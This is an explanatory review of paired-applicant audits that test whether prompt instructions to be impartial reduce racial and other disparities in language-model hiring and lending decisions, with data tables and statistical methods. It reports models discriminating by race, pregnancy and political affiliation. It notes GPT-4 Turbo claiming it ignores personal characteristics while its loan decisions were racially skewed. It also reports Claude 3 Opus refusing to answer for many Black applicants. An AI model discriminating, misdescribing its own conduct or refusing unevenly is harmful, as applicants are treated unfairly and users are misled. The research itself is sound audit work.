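# Do Instructions to Be Impartial Change Language Model Decisions in Hiring and Lending?

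## How paired-applicant audits work on people and on language models

Large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, now help to decide who gets a job interview and who gets a loan. A recruiter can give a model a résumé and ask for a yes or no, and a lender can give it an applicant's income, debts and neighbourhood and ask for an approval or denial. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) puts AI adoption among mortgage lenders at 38% in 2024. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims of hiring discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the case as the first of its kind.

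An employer or lender worried about discrimination by a language model can easily add a sentence to the prompt, the text the model receives along with the application. The sentence may tell the model not to discriminate, to ignore race or gender, or to obey anti-discrimination law. Researchers disagree about what such an impartiality instruction achieves, and in particular about whether a smaller measured disparity means that race has stopped affecting the decisions or only that its effect has become harder to detect. Most of their evidence comes from paired-applicant audits, a method decades older than language models, in which researchers submit the same application twice and change only a sign of the applicant's group.

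### Fictitious applicants in the field

Ordinary employment statistics cannot show whether employers discriminate, because any difference in who gets hired might come from things employers know about applicants that the statistics leave out. American researchers tried to avoid this problem by sending pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to apply for the same jobs in person. But the actors were never quite identical, and they knew the purpose of the study and could act on it. They also cost so much that studies used few pairs, so one badly matched pair could skew a result. British researchers had been sending written applications instead since about 1970.

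Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, brought the written method to the United States on a large scale. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and one résumé in each pair had a distinctively Black name. The researchers took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and tested them on passers-by in Chicago. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were common among Black babies, because too few people took them for Black names. They assigned names to résumés at random, so the same résumé went to one employer under the name Emily Walsh and to another under the name Lakisha Washington.

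Of the 4,870 résumés, those with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. The gap, meaning one group's acceptance rate minus the other's, was 3.2 percentage points. Having a White name raised the callback rate by as much as eight more years of experience did.

Employers treated the two groups equally for 1,166 of the 1,323 advertisements, though for 1,103 of those they called nobody. They favoured the White applicants in 111 cases and the Black applicants in 46. The 3.2 points are therefore a net figure, in which the cases favouring Black applicants offset some of those favouring White applicants.

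*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 140 such studies in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination was widespread and had changed little over time. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

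Hanson, Hawley and colleagues (2016) ran a paired audit of mortgage lending in 2012, reported in *Discrimination in Mortgage Lending*. They e-mailed 5,181 mortgage loan originators, the licensed salespeople who are usually a borrower's first contact. Each originator received two enquiries a week apart, from senders with names such as Jake Krueger or Jamal Washington, and some enquiries also mentioned a credit score. Of the 3,882 originators who heard from one White and one Black sender, 1,932 answered both and 632 answered neither. Another 694 answered only the White sender and 624 only the Black one, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a Black name reduced the chance of a reply about as much as a credit score 71 points lower.

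More than a third of these originators answered only one of the two e-mails, and they split almost evenly over which. Some will have been on holiday for one of the two weeks, so not all of these uneven replies reflect discrimination in one direction or the other.

### The same file, judged twice

Neither team could send the same person the same document twice, because the person would have noticed. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent each employer four different résumés. Hanson and colleagues varied the greetings and phrasing, and often the credit scores. Random assignment spreads these differences evenly across the two groups, so comparing their averages is still valid, but the results can't show whether the name decided a particular employer's response.

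A language model can start each request afresh, so a researcher can submit an application, change only the name, and submit it again. If the decision changes, the researcher can see that change, called a flip, on a single application. Gao and colleagues used this method in their audit, which they modelled on the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they wrote four pairs of profiles. The two profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer with one word, yes or no. They ran all 24,024 pairs through each of fourteen models.

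Researchers can also measure things in models that they cannot measure in people. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, recorded the probability a model assigned to the word "yes", which can register a change too small to alter the decision. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted artificial disparities of known size in a set of rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimate for a planted 0.10 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Field experimenters seldom know how large a disparity their method would miss. Researchers can also have a model judge all the applications again with an impartiality instruction added, which no employer would tolerate.

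Models can answer identical inputs differently, so some files will flip even when nothing about the applicant has changed. Auditors usually set a model's temperature, which governs how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero. Gao and colleagues take this to make each answer deterministic, but some variation remains. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) reports that accuracy on a set of college mathematics questions varied across 20 runs at temperature zero with identical inputs and a fixed seed. Auditors can account for this variation by running each version more than once. In *Bias in the Tails* (2026), Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues had models summarise each résumé twice under every name. They treated only the variation beyond that found between two runs with the same name as an effect of the name.

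### Labels, names and proxies

The signal, the detail that conveys group membership, comes in three kinds. One kind is a label, which states the group outright. Tamkin and colleagues wrote 70 decision questions, on matters from job offers to parole, with blanks for age, race and gender. They filled the blanks with every combination to get 9,450 questions. Labels are unambiguous, but few real résumés include the applicant's race.

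Names are more realistic than racial labels, but they are a weaker signal of race. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the labels with names in the same questions, the differences between racial groups became much smaller. Names also hint at class and age, and they work only if the reader infers the intended group. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) checked this by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) supplied no résumé and had models write an e-mail telling a named applicant the outcome. It tried 300 first names and compared acceptance rates over more than two million e-mails.

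A proxy is a detail that correlates with group membership without stating it, such as a college, a city or a neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues use the property's location as a proxy and never mention the applicant's race. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications from HMDA data, the public records that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, all from areas with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. They then made a second version of each application, with the property in a mostly White area of the same metropolitan region. The two versions differ in the minority share of the local population and in the area's income relative to the region. The researchers kept the incomes within 10% of each other, but an underwriter could justify giving some weight to area income, so these pairs isolate race slightly less well than pairs that differ only in a name.

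Many audits combine signals. Keita and colleagues gave each of 2,484 anonymised résumés a name, an honorific, pronouns, a line about affiliations and a few adjectives, in twelve versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. This resembles a real résumé more than a first name alone does, but it makes it impossible to tell which detail affected the decisions. Bertrand and Mullainathan had avoided affiliations for fear that they would convey more than race. When Keita and colleagues checked the signals, four models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions but identified the White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The audit's comparison of Black and White applicants is therefore closer to a comparison of applicants whose race the models can recognise with applicants whose race they cannot.

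The choice also affects how clear an instruction is. "Ignore the applicant's race" applies directly to a race label, but it is much less clear what it requires of a model that is given only a neighbourhood. One of the instructions in the mortgage audit therefore tells the model not to consider neighbourhood composition.

### Measuring what an instruction does

In this invented example, an auditor submits 1,000 files to a model, each once with a White name and once with a Black name, then repeats the test with an impartiality instruction in the prompt.

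| | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in both versions | 800 | 810 |
| Accepted only as White | 90 | 40 |
| Accepted only as Black | 10 | 30 |
| Accepted in neither | 100 | 120 |
| White acceptance rate | 89% | 85% |
| Black acceptance rate | 81% | 84% |
| Gap | 8 points | 1 point |
| Flips | 100 | 70 |

Without the instruction, the model accepts 890 White versions and 810 Black versions, a gap of 8 points. With the instruction, the gap is 1 point. The effect of the instruction is the difference between the two gaps, 7 points. Here, White acceptances fall by 4 points and Black acceptances rise by 3.

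The number of flips, or files on which the decision changes with the name, falls only from 100 to 70. That is a drop of less than a third, while the gap shrinks by seven-eighths. The number of files that succeed only under a Black name rises from 10 to 30, so at least 20 files that did not favor the Black name before now do. An auditor who reported only the gap would miss this. This is one way an instruction could mask a disparity without removing it.

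To judge whether a gap could be luck, auditors use McNemar's test. It sets aside every file that got the same decision twice, since those files cannot favour anyone, and works with the two unequal cells. If the name gave neither group an advantage, an unequal file would be as likely to fall in one cell as in the other, like a tossed coin. With *b* files accepted only as White and *c* only as Black, the statistic in the form Gao and colleagues use is

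(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 would turn up by chance less than one time in twenty. Without the instruction the example gives 79² / 100, or 62.4, far beyond luck. With the instruction it gives 9² / 70, or 1.2, which is unremarkable. For the mortgage originators, the 694 and 624 unequal replies give 3.6, just short of the line.

What the test examines is the balance between the two cells, not their size. Real audits show how far apart those can be.

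| Who decided | Pairs | Only White accepted | Only Black accepted | Gap (points) | Unequal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage originators, 2012 | 3,882 | 694 | 624 | +1.8 | 34% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24,024 | 953 | 443 | +2.1 | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24,024 | 871 | 904 | −0.1 | 7.4% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 24,024 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.2 | 11.7% |

The three models come from the audit by Gao and colleagues. GPT-3.5-turbo has a clear gap in favour of White names. GPT-5.4-mini has no detectable gap but more flips. GPT-oss-120b also has no detectable gap, but it gave callbacks to only about 13% of applications, so over 40% of the callbacks for White-named versions were lost when the name changed. Nghiem and colleagues call a gap favouring one group directional bias and flips without such a gap symmetric instability, and they warn that ordinary fairness audits may miss the instability. It is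 hard to tell here how much of the instability is due to the names, because the counts include no repeat runs under the same name.

A gap that is significant before the instruction and not significant after it does not show that the instruction worked. Suppose the example had only 100 files, with 9 unequal files in one direction and 1 in the other before the instruction, and 4 and 3 after it. The first gap would still pass McNemar's test and the second would still fail. The instruction's effect would again be 7 points, but its margin of error would be about plus or minus 8 points if the flips under the two prompts fell on unrelated files, so the effect could well be zero. With 1,000 files, the margin is about 2.5 points and the effect is clearly above zero.

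The same problem appears in the 2004 résumé data, with résumé quality in place of the instruction. A better résumé raised callbacks by 2.3 points for White names, which was close to significant, and by 0.5 points for Black names, which was far from it. The gains differ by 1.8 points, with a standard error of roughly 1.6, so on these four rates alone quality may have helped both groups equally, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found the contrast striking.

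An auditor therefore has to vary the instruction as well as the name, running every file four times, under each name with and without the instruction. For each prompt, the auditor scores a file +1 if the model accepts it only as White, −1 if only as Black and 0 otherwise. The auditor then subtracts each file's score with the instruction from its score without it. The average of these differences across all files is the effect of the instruction, and their spread is used to calculate the margin of error. Agarwal and colleagues collected their data this way, running both versions of 8,373 applications through a baseline prompt and three different instructions on each of four models, for a total of 267,936 decisions.

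The files have to be the same throughout because applications differ from one another far more than the groups do. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their prompt for a subset of hiring files, the new wording seemed to turn the ratings against Black names, with a raw difference of −0.32. But Black and White names were on different applications in that subset. When they compared ratings on shared applications, the effect of the wording was −0.01.

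### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

A paired audit measures whether otherwise identical applicants get the same decision. It cannot measure the overall gap in outcomes between real groups of applicants, who also differ in other ways. In 2023, according to HMDA figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for a standard type of home-purchase loan and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants. That 10.8-point gap combines any unequal treatment with the effects of differences in income, debt, credit history and choice of lender. Some disparity remains after controlling for the main financial measures.

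Gaebler and colleagues measured both quantities on the same 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They first had GPT-3.5 score the original applications from 1 to 5 and compared how often each group met a cutoff, the kind of figure New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish for automated hiring tools. Black and Hispanic applicants met a cutoff of 5 more often than White applicants and a cutoff of 4 less often, while the groups were nearly level at 3. These estimates were imprecise, and even with exact ones the researchers could not have told whether the model favoured a group or the group had stronger candidates. So they made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, and had the models score them. Any difference in scores between versions of the same application had to come from the details the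 researchers had changed.

Gaebler and colleagues point out a limitation of the second method. A screening program that deletes every name and pronoun before scoring will always pass an audit that varies only names and pronouns, but it can still mark people down for colleges, addresses or phrasing that correlate with race. An impartiality instruction could likewise eliminate the gap in a paired audit without changing the acceptance rates of real groups. Critics also dispute how far invented applicants can stand in for real ones.

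Differences in treatment also need not match differences in outcomes. Hanson, Hawley and Martin (2017), in *Does Differential Treatment Translate to Differential Outcomes for Minority Borrowers?*, matched the branches in the mortgage e-mail experiment to 27,648 real loans made nearby in the same year. The gap between a branch's reply rates to White and Black senders was unrelated to a Black borrower's chance of having a high-cost loan. But Black borrowers were more likely to have such a loan where branches replied more often to Black senders, by about 2.4 points for every 35-point rise in the reply rate. A reply may have been the first step in steering a customer towards an expensive loan, and those branches would have scored well in an audit of replies.

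## The view that a plain instruction removes the disparity

The simplest view is that a model will mostly treat applicants alike if the prompt tells it to. This is plausible because companies train chat models to follow instructions, and the text the models learn from includes the anti-discrimination statutes. A race stated on an application should also be easy to ignore. The view has practical appeal too, since an employer or lender who rents a model from another company usually can't retrain it but can always edit the prompt.

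The main evidence comes from two audits. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic published an audit of the company's own model, Claude 2.0. In 2024, finance professors at Lehigh University and Babson College released an audit of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Both teams found sizeable disparities, which mostly went away when they added a sentence or two to the prompt.

### Ten instructions for Claude 2.0

Tamkin and colleagues used a language model to write 96 decision questions and discarded 26 by hand, for example because "yes" was not clearly good for the applicant. The remaining 70 include mortgages, job offers and work visas, but also merchandise refunds and the judging of a figure-skating competition. Each is about a paragraph long and gives considerations on both sides. In one, a firm is deciding whether to hire an accountant who has glowing references but would need a lot of training.

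The researchers measured disparities with a "discrimination score". They converted the probability *p* that the model gave to "yes" into log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A group's score is the average difference in log odds between its members and a comparison group, with the question and the other characteristics held fixed. The baseline applicant is a 60-year-old White man. A score of zero means equal treatment, and a positive score means that the model favours the group. A difference in raw probabilities would understate favouritism when the probability is already close to 100% and has little room to rise. For example, a score of 1.0 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%.

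With no instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-White groups, and disfavoured people over 60. The researchers tried ten instructions to remove these disparities. On race, that meant removing a preference for minority applicants, the opposite of the bias that field experiments had found in human employers.

| Instruction | What it adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Really don't discriminate (three versions) | It is "really" important that demographic characteristics do not influence the decision, with the word used once, twice or four times |
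| Don't use affirmative action | The user does not support affirmative action, and it should have no bearing on the decision |
| Illegal to discriminate | Demographics must not influence the decision, whether for or against disadvantaged groups, and either kind of discrimination would cause legal trouble |
| Ignore demographics | The full profile appears only because of a technical quirk, the law forbids using protected characteristics, and the model should decide as if it had seen a redacted profile |
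| Illegal + ignore | Both of the previous two, with a warning about lawsuits |
| Be unbiased | The answer should be unbiased and should not rely on stereotypes |
| Think aloud | The model should first reason about how to avoid bias, then answer |
| Think aloud, with a warning | The same, plus a note that the model's own biases tend to favour historically disadvantaged groups |

The three instructions that mention the law worked best, bringing the scores close to zero across the groups. Some of the others reduced the scores only moderately. With "illegal to discriminate" and "ignore demographics", the average score over seven groups was about 0.15, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 54%, or one of 90% to 91%. Both instructions are unusually explicit. A bare request not to discriminate leaves unclear whether favouring a disadvantaged group counts as discrimination, and such favouring accounted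 for most of this model's disparity.

An instruction could also produce equal treatment by making the model give everyone the same answer, so Tamkin and colleagues checked whether the instructed decisions still correlated with the original ones. For the same two instructions, the correlation was about 92%, so the model still distinguished strong cases from weak ones in much the same way. But the correlation could stay near 100% even if an instruction made the model slightly harsher on everybody.

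The original decisions are also an odd standard, because they contain the bias that the instruction is supposed to remove. A better standard is the blinded decision, which the model gives when nothing in the application signals race or gender. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) makes that comparison for a Qwen model and a GPT model. Telling the models not to discriminate reduced their bias in favour of Black people but did not eliminate it, and it moved their answers further from the blinded ones.

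Rewording alone probably doesn't explain why the best instructions nearly eliminated the overall pattern of favouritism. Tamkin and colleagues also rewrote their questions in several styles, with no impartiality instruction. An emotional style enlarged the disparities and a formal bulleted list shrank them, and the scores varied about as much between styles as between instructions. But the overall pattern remained in every style.

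*Compared to What?* (2026) examines this problem using the same 70 scenarios and two sizes of a different model, Llama 3.1. It compares the effect of changing an applicant's race, gender or age with the effect of paraphrasing the prompt to a similar degree. None of the 14 demographic contrasts stood out from the paraphrases on either model. The paper notes that this does not contradict the Claude 2.0 result, since the models differ. But the finding suggests a control that neither of the two main audits used, adding a harmless sentence of similar length to see whether the gap changes anyway.

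### An equal-opportunity statement and 334 résumés

Evidence from actual résumés is more limited. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, took 334 résumés from information technology, teaching and construction. They gave the résumés Black and White male and female names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, then asked GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude whether each résumé suited a job category.

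With no instruction in the prompt, they found no detectable gap by race or gender. But they had few résumés, and their statistical test compared group totals instead of pairs, so it would probably have missed a two-point gap like the one Gao and colleagues later found in GPT-3.5. Either way, they measured no racial gap that an instruction could close.

Gaps on other characteristics were large. The researchers added a line to some résumés stating that the applicant was pregnant, had taken two years of parental leave, or volunteered for the Democratic or Republican Party. Claude was much less likely to accept the pregnant applicants and the Republicans. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test on Bard and Claude with an "Equal Opportunity Employer" statement in the prompt, like those American companies put at the bottom of job advertisements. The table gives Claude's gaps without and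 with the statement, in percentage points, among résumés that belonged to the job category.

| Difference between versions | Information technology | Teaching | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant or not | 27.9 → 2.1 | 30.4 → 5.4 | 44.6 → 4.0 |
| Maternity leave or not | 5.8 → 3.3 | 6.4 → 2.0 | 15.2 → 14.3 |
| Democrat or Republican | 47.1 → 48.3 | 38.7 → 39.7 | 33.9 → 34.4 |

The pregnancy row is the best support this view has in hiring. A stock phrase that doesn't discuss the individual case cut a gap of 45 points to 4. The same phrase had no effect on the gap for political affiliation. One plausible reason is that federal law forbids pregnancy discrimination, while only some American jurisdictions protect political affiliation, so the model may have taken "equal opportunity" to cover only pregnancy. If so, a general instruction will work best on the characteristics people usually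 associate with such language.

The result also depends on which résumés are counted. The researchers included résumés from the other occupations, which the model should reject. Across all résumés, the pregnancy gaps fell less, from 31 points to 3 for information technology, from 39 to 13 for teaching and from 33 to 14 for construction. The maternity-leave gap for construction jobs grew from 20 points to 32.

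Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that these were early models. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), which tested for bias by background, gender and age in several languages, found that instructions in the prompt reduced bias much more effectively in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5. Models that follow instructions better in general may well follow an instruction to be impartial better too.

### A thousand mortgage applications in six versions

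*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test. The researchers drew 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data, all for conventional 30-year mortgages on the applicant's main home. The public records leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned scores of 640 (fair), 715 (about average) and 790 (very good). Each application came in six versions, one for each combination of two races and three scores, making 6,000 in all.

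The prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, debt-to-income ratio, state, credit score and the applicant's race. GPT-4 Turbo was asked to answer 1 to approve the loan or 0 to deny it, and to choose an interest rate from 3% to 10% in half-point steps.

The researchers then estimated this equation, once for approvals and once for interest rates:

*y* = β₁ × CreditScore + β₂ × Black + φ + *u*

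Here *y* is the model's answer on one version of one loan, Black is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a White one, and *u* is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. φ is a loan fixed effect, a separate constant for each of the 1,000 loans. It accounts for everything the six versions of a loan share, such as income and property value, so β₂ reflects only differences between Black and White versions of the same loan. Because every loan appears equally often under each race, subtracting one group's average from the other's would give the same β₂. The equation is useful because it also measures the effect of the credit score, which can be compared with the effect of race to judge its size.

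GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and offered them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was as large as the effect of lowering a White applicant's credit score by about 120 points, and the interest rate gap was as large as the effect of lowering it by about 30 points.

The gaps were wider for weaker applicants, reaching 13.3 points and 47 basis points at a score of 654. Bowen and colleagues estimated that such a borrower would pay about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years on a loan of average size.

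When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it answered that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics, but its evaluations evidently did not follow this rule.

Bowen and colleagues tested one possible defence of the model, that race predicts risk beyond what the other figures show. They matched 1,000 approved loans to records from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. These records contain borrowers' true credit scores and show who later fell behind on payments. After adjusting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio, the model's suggested rates were 5.5 basis points higher for Black borrowers when the prompt left out race, which could be due to chance, and 43 basis points higher when it included the borrower's true race. Real lenders charged Black borrowers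 about 3 basis points more after the same adjustments, which could also be due to chance. Black borrowers were not detectably more likely to fall behind, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several percentage points in either direction.

### "Use no bias"

To test mitigation, the researchers placed "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each of the two questions and reran all 6,000 versions. They added terms to the equation for the instruction and for the combination of the instruction with a Black applicant. The coefficient on the combination measures how much the instruction changed the gap. They separately tested a legal wording, which told the model to "comply with the Fair Lending Act and ECOA" (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending).

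The table below combines Bowen and colleagues' reported averages with their estimates of each instruction's effect. The first column comes from another of their experiments, in which they submitted the same applications without the line stating the applicant's race.

| | Race omitted | Race stated, no instruction | "Use no bias" | Legal wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White approval rate | 95% | 96% | 96% | 91% |
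| Black approval rate | 95% | 87% | 96% | 89% |
| Approval gap (points) | – | 8.5 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Average rate, White | 4.43% | 4.38% | 4.27% | 4.56% |
| Average rate, Black | 4.43% | 4.73% | 4.41% | 4.81% |
| Rate gap (basis points) | – | 35 | 14 | 25 |

The instruction "use no bias" reduced the gap between Black and White approval rates to a tenth of a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. It closed the gap for applicants with low credit scores as well as high ones. Black approvals rose by nearly nine points, while White approvals stayed where they were. Both groups ended up within about a point of the approval rate with race omitted, so on average the instruction had nearly the same effect as deleting the race line. These averages do not show whether individual loans got the same decisions they would have with race omitted, because the researchers did not count how many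 decisions changed.

The trade publication National Mortgage News titled its article on the study *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*. Bowen and colleagues claim less. They do not propose their sentence as the best one for every setting, and they recommend that lenders test a system for disparities and then look for a fix.

### Interest rates and the cost to White applicants

The instruction cut the gap in interest rates by about 60%, from 35 basis points to 14, but the remaining gap is far too large to be chance. The model could only choose rates in half-point steps, so a gap of 14 basis points would result if 28% of Black versions got a rate one step above their White counterparts and the rest got the same rate. Before the instruction, the equivalent figure was 70%. The gap is still wider for applicants with weak credit, at about 17 basis points for a credit score of 654.

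White applicants' rates changed too, falling by 11 basis points, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the instruction simply stopped the model from using race. Without the instruction, stating that an applicant was White had lowered the rate by 5 basis points compared with leaving race out, so ignoring race should have raised White applicants' rates slightly. Instead, they fell to 16 basis points below the race-omitted level. Black applicants' rates ended up only 2 basis points below that level, so the remaining gap came from the lower rates given to White applicants.

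The words "no bias" may have worked partly as a request for leniency. The instruction also slightly weakened the effect of credit scores on interest rates. For White applicants, a 61-point rise in the score lowered the rate by 63 basis points without the instruction and by 58 with it. Testing whether the instruction lowers rates in general would require adding it to applications that don't mention race, which the researchers did not do. The result would matter to lenders, because an instruction added for fairness might also be lowering the rates they charge.

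The legal wording closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap. But about two-thirds of the improvement in approvals came from turning down more White applicants, whose approval rate fell by 4.2 percentage points while the Black rate rose by 1.9. Interest rates rose for both groups, by 18 basis points for White applicants and 7.5 for Black applicants, and the gap narrowed only because the White increase was larger. The rate for Black applicants was 30 basis points above the race-omitted rate before the instruction and 38 above it after.

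A lender could not have predicted this result from the earlier audit, where legal language was among the most effective wordings on Claude 2.0. The two audits differ in model, task, exact wording and the direction of the original disparity, and any of these differences might explain the result.

### Why a yes-or-no answer can look clean

If the audit had asked only whether to approve each loan, the instruction would have appeared to remove the disparity completely. The approval result probably looks better than the interest-rate result because approvals are less sensitive to small effects. Race can change an approval only when the application is close to the cutoff, and GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of White versions, so most applications were not close. The interest rate could take fifteen values, so a small effect of race was more likely to change it.

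Bowen and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the plain prompt, with no instruction, on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight charged Black applicants higher rates, but only five were less likely to approve them. The smaller Llama 3 model approved every application but gave Black applicants rates 7 basis points higher. The larger Llama 3 approved 99% of both groups, with rates 24 basis points higher for Black applicants. The 2023 version of GPT-4 approved the two groups equally and charged Black applicants 9 basis points more.

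When an instruction closes an approval gap, race may still affect the model's assessment, but too little to change many approvals. The remaining 14 basis points suggest this happened with GPT-4 Turbo. Tamkin and colleagues, who measured the probability of a "yes" rather than the answer itself, also found that their best instructions left a small disparity.

Sometimes a model treats applicants unequally by answering less often for one group. Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for nearly all White applicants but only 74% of Black applicants, even with up to ten attempts per applicant. Many of its refusals included an objection to race being in the application. A lender that relied on it would have been slower to serve Black applicants, even if its completed decisions were fair.

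### Names, cities and a single model

Lenders are unlikely to put an applicant's race in a prompt. Bowen and colleagues accept that stated race is an artificial signal, so they ran two further experiments without it. In one, they gave applicants names that more than 80% of survey respondents had identified as Black or as White. Applicants with Black names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often and got interest rates 10 basis points higher. In the other, they named the applicant's city, using the cities in each state with the largest and smallest Black shares of the population. Approvals did not differ detectably, but interest rates were 6 basis points higher in the cities with larger Black shares.

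The city figure may understate the effect where a city strongly signals race. In Georgia, the comparison was between Stonecrest, which is 92% Black, and Alpharetta, which is 10% Black. In Montana, it was between Great Falls, at 1.2%, and Bozeman, at 0.6%, a difference that could hardly signal race. In twelve states, the two cities' Black population shares were less than five percentage points apart.

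The researchers did not try "use no bias" in either experiment, so the instruction is untested on the signals a lender's prompt would be most likely to contain. Its success when race is stated doesn't guarantee that it would work here, because a prompt with only a name or a city has no statement of race for the model to disregard.

The interest-rate gap was 14 basis points with race stated and the instruction in place, and 10 with only a name and no instruction. A lender who deleted the race line but left the names in would therefore have had a slightly smaller interest-rate gap than one who kept the race line and told the model to ignore it.

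The mitigation result also comes from a single model. Without an instruction, the eight models' approval gaps ranged from zero to 32 points, so there is no reason to assume they would all respond to the same instruction in the same way. The conference slides by Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026), also titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, report the same estimates for GPT-4 Turbo and do not report testing the instruction on any newer model. The researchers also did not test it on the other groups that fared worse under the plain prompt. Hispanic applicants had interest rates 12 basis points higher than applicants whose race was not stated, and 70-year-olds had rates 17 basis points higher than 30-year-olds.

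Bowen and colleagues repeated the plain prompt on GPT-4 Turbo in July 2024, three months after the main experiments, and found that the approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the interest-rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. They did not retest the instruction, so nobody knows whether it would have closed the larger gaps. A lender that tests its prompt once and then relies on it would not notice such a change.

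Both audits also used prompts with little detail. Claude 2.0 received a paragraph about each person, and GPT-4 Turbo received a dozen lines of loan data. Neither prompt included the details about the company and its standards that an employer or lender would normally supply. Karvonen and Marks later found that instructions of this kind failed when they added such details to hiring prompts.

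## The view that instructions fail when hiring cases look real

An employer's real prompt would probably include the company's name, what it looks for in its staff and a tight limit on how many applicants can advance. On this view, an impartiality instruction that seems to work without these details can't be trusted to work once they are added.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) provide the main evidence in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They added realistic context to the simple kind of test behind the first view and left the instructions in place. Racial gaps rose from close to zero to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black applicants. Women also gained an advantage over men.

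### From a bare prompt to a job at Meta

Karvonen and Marks used the same 120 information technology résumés as Veldanda and colleagues, but dropped nine very long ones from most runs. They made four versions of each résumé, Black or White and male or female, using the name, e-mail address and pronouns to signal race and gender. The remaining 111 résumés gave 222 Black–White pairs. Karvonen and Marks tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four smaller ones that anyone can download.

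The prompt described the model as a candidate screening agent and included a yes-or-no question about whether to interview the applicant, along with one of four instructions.

| Instruction | What it tells the model |
|---|---|
| Legal reminder | Discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and the company does not want political bias either |
| Both directions | Demographics must not influence the decision, whether for or against disadvantaged groups, and either would cause legal trouble (adapted from Tamkin and colleagues) |
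| Hidden assumptions | If an applicant lacks a requirement, check that the job really needs it and that it is not an arbitrary filter that excludes protected groups |
| Equity statement | Three paragraphs on judging by skills and evidence, with a warning that a well-meaning system may consistently favour one group |

The "hidden assumptions" text is not really an impartiality instruction, because it never tells the model to ignore race. A model could reasonably interpret it as a reason to be more lenient with applicants from protected groups.

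For the realistic version, Karvonen and Marks added a line saying that Meta was hiring for mid-level information technology roles in three cities, followed by a long extract from the company's careers page. Other runs used General Motors or Palantir. Some runs also had a selection limit, which said that the company gets more than 200 applications, can interview 10 people and wants only the top 10% or so. (Ten out of 200 is 5%, so the limit doesn't quite agree with itself.)

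The table gives each model's results averaged over the four instructions, without the selection limit. A positive gap favours Black applicants.

| Model | Accepted, bare prompt | Accepted, Meta prompt | Gap, bare prompt (points) | Gap, Meta prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
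| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 |

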